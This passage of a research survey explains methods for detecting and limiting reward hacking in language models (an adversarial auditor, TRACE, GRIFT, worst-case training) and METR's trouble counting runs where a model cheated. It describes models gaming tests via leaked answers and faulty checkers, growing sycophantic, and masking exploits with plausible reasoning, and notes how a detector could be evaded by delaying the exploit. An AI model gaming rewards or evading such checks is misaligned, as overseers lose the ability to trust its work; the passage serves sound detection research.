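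An auditor trained on sycophancy also worked fairly well on length, and vice versa, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from code gaming was much weaker, with AUCs of 0.55 to 0.62. Training a hacker only to game code tests also raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%.

The auditor can't detect a fault that the preferred answers share. If people consistently preferred flattery and the check on those answers missed it, flattery would look genuine to the auditor.

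### How little reasoning earns the reward

A model that has found a loophole may still write out plausible reasoning, which makes the hack hard to spot by reading. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, measure how much of that reasoning the model needed. Their method, TRACE, requires the model, its proxy reward and the version of the model from before training, but no known hacks:

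1. Cut the written reasoning off at several points.
2. At each point, make the model answer immediately, and compute the average proxy reward over a few attempts.
3. Plot this reward against the share of the reasoning the model was allowed to use, and measure the area under the curve.
4. Flag the answer if the area exceeds the original model's average.

If an honest model can solve a problem only after 80% of its reasoning, the area is about 0.2. A model that copies a leaked answer can earn the reward from the start, so its area is close to 1.

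The researchers planted two kinds of loophole. Some prompts contained the solution, which in maths problems they disguised as a problem number. In other cases the checker was faulty, accepting any negative number in maths or any program containing the word "else". They identified true hacks of the first kind by replacing the solution in the prompt with a wrong one and checking whether the model's answer became wrong too.

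On maths problems with a hint, TRACE reached an F1 near 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter language model that read the reasoning levelled off near 0.7. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6, and a 32-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning scored below 0.1. The paper gives no false-alarm rates, and F1 alone doesn't determine them. An F1 of 0.6 could mean that the method catches 75% of hacks but half of its flags are wrong.

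TRACE assumes that exploiting the loophole takes less reasoning than solving the task. If an exploit takes many steps, the method may miss it, although the model is then more likely to mention the exploit in its reasoning. Easy questions cause false positives, because a model that isn't using the loophole may reach the answer long before it stops writing. Multiple-choice questions are also unsuitable, since a model can guess without much reasoning. If the original model already exploits hints, the threshold will be too high.

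The researchers also used TRACE to look for unknown loopholes. They divided the answers into two clusters by score and asked a language model to compare them. The model correctly identified the leaked problem numbers, but the researchers had told it that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question. The test therefore gives little evidence that the method can find a loophole nobody suspects.

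### Gradient fingerprints

Reading the answer and timing the reward both treat the model as a black box that produces text. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) instead use the gradient, the direction in which training would change the model's parameters to make a given response more probable. They expect honest and hacked responses to produce different gradients.

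GRIFT needs the model's weights and a collection of its responses. For each response, it computes the gradients for small sets of parameters added to the five layers that change the representation most, then compresses them to 1,024 numbers. A standard algorithm uses these numbers to sort the responses into two clusters. A person then inspects the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster and decides which cluster contains the reward hacking, though in the experiments a strong language model did this. GRIFT scores other responses by which centre they are closer to.

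GRIFT needs 32 inspected responses but no prior knowledge of the loophole. On code with leaked solutions, its F1 was around 80%, compared with 60% for TRACE and 10% for a language model that read the reasoning. On multiple-choice logic questions, where the hack was to guess the right answer after faulty reasoning, the figures were about 80%, 60% and 40%. Another language model, GPT-5, supplied the reference labels for the logic questions, so they are less certain than those for code.

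The paper reports no false-alarm rate, but the make-up of the clusters gives some idea of the errors. Early in training on maths problems, replacing the hints showed that 82% of responses in the honest cluster and 34% in the hacking cluster were genuine, so about a third of the flags were wrong. On code, only 55% to 59% of the honest cluster was genuine, even though the inspecting model had approved at least 94% of the examples it saw there.

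GRIFT also got worse on maths once more than 90% of responses were hacks, because the clustering algorithm tends to form groups of similar size, so it is more useful for detecting hacking early.

The researchers then used the detectors to choose training data. On maths problems with leaked answers, uninterrupted training left the model with 5.7% true accuracy, compared with 48.4% after training without leaks. Stopping early gave 30.5%. Further training on responses that GRIFT classified as honest raised this to 37.1%, compared with 35.0% using TRACE and 32.0% using randomly chosen correct responses. On code, training on GRIFT's selection raised true accuracy from 19.6% to 23.3%, while the other two selections lowered it to between 15% and 16%.

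### Training against the worst plausible reward

In their April 2026 paper, Liu, Sun and Zheng assume only that the true reward has correlation r with the proxy reward under the reference policy. They then look for the policy that does best under the worst reward consistent with that correlation. They don't try to detect whether the proxy has diverged from the true reward.

If we scale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, any candidate for the true reward has the form

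$$R = rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Q,$$

where Q also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with P. Nobody knows Q, so the method assumes the worst. The most damaging Q assigns low values to the outputs that the new policy produces more often than the reference policy, beyond what P explains. The expected reward is then

$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[P] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[P]^2}.$$

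The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}} - 1)^2$ under the reference policy. It grows large when a rare output becomes common. If the 1% exploit in the earlier example became the only answer, χ² would be 99, while the KL divergence would be 4.6.

If the assumption about r is true, this expression is a lower bound on the new policy's improvement in true reward, measured in standard deviations. In the earlier example, the policy that maximises it gives 96% correct answers and 4% exploits. A few exploits remain because the correlation alone doesn't rule out that they are the best answers.

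The result depends on r. If the developer assumed a correlation of 0.99 instead of 0.92, the exploit would score highest under every candidate reward, and the method would produce only exploits. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. They tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 to 0.9.

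The bound also covers only outputs that the reference policy sometimes produces. For any others, the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward might be, so in theory the method should avoid them. In practice, a network has to estimate $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and it can miss rare outputs. Policies trained with an earlier method by Laidlaw and colleagues, which also penalises χ², sometimes reached situations that the reference policy never did. Training the estimating network for longer made this much less common.

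The researchers compared the two methods in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood-sugar control and watering tomatoes, and on a language-model task. Their method had better worst-case rewards, as expected since it maximises them, and remained competitive on the true reward. A variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features can show which features make a policy most vulnerable, but it did less well when the true reward depended on features missing from its list.

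### What has to be trusted

Two companies could have identical data, but if one wants thorough answers and the other wants brief ones, long answers exploit the proxy reward only for the second company. Every method in this section therefore relies on a trusted sample or an assumption about the true objective.

| Method | What it takes on trust | What can happen if that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| IR³ | The known hacks are typical of those that matter | It misses other kinds of hack |
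| Adversarial auditor | The preferred answers are genuine | It treats a shared bias as quality |
| TRACE | The original model doesn't hack, and hacking takes less reasoning | Its threshold is too high, or laborious hacks pass |
| GRIFT | The two clusters separate hacking from honest work, and the inspector can tell which is which | It flags honest responses |
| Worst-case training | The assumed correlation is right | Training can favour the exploit |

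This trust is hardest to maintain when the detector's output becomes part of the reward. Wang and colleagues expect that penalising high TRACE scores would teach a model to delay its exploit until the end of its reasoning. The auditor has some protection because it trained against a hacker that tried to evade it, but the new policy may still find an exploit the hacker never tried.

### Counting runs that cheated

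Even when someone has labelled the hacks, it may be unclear how to count them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, faced this problem in June 2026 when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The horizon was 11.3 hours if runs labelled as cheating counted as failures, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR didn't consider these figures robust.

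The difference is so large partly because success rates can fall slowly as tasks get longer. An increase from 11.3 to 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings. If the success rate fell by five percentage points with each doubling, reclassifying 23% of the runs at every task length would produce the whole difference.

Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate what the model can do honestly, because it might have been able to solve the task properly. Counting the run as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out cheating runs would create a selection problem if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't otherwise solve, because the remaining tasks would be easier for it than the full set.
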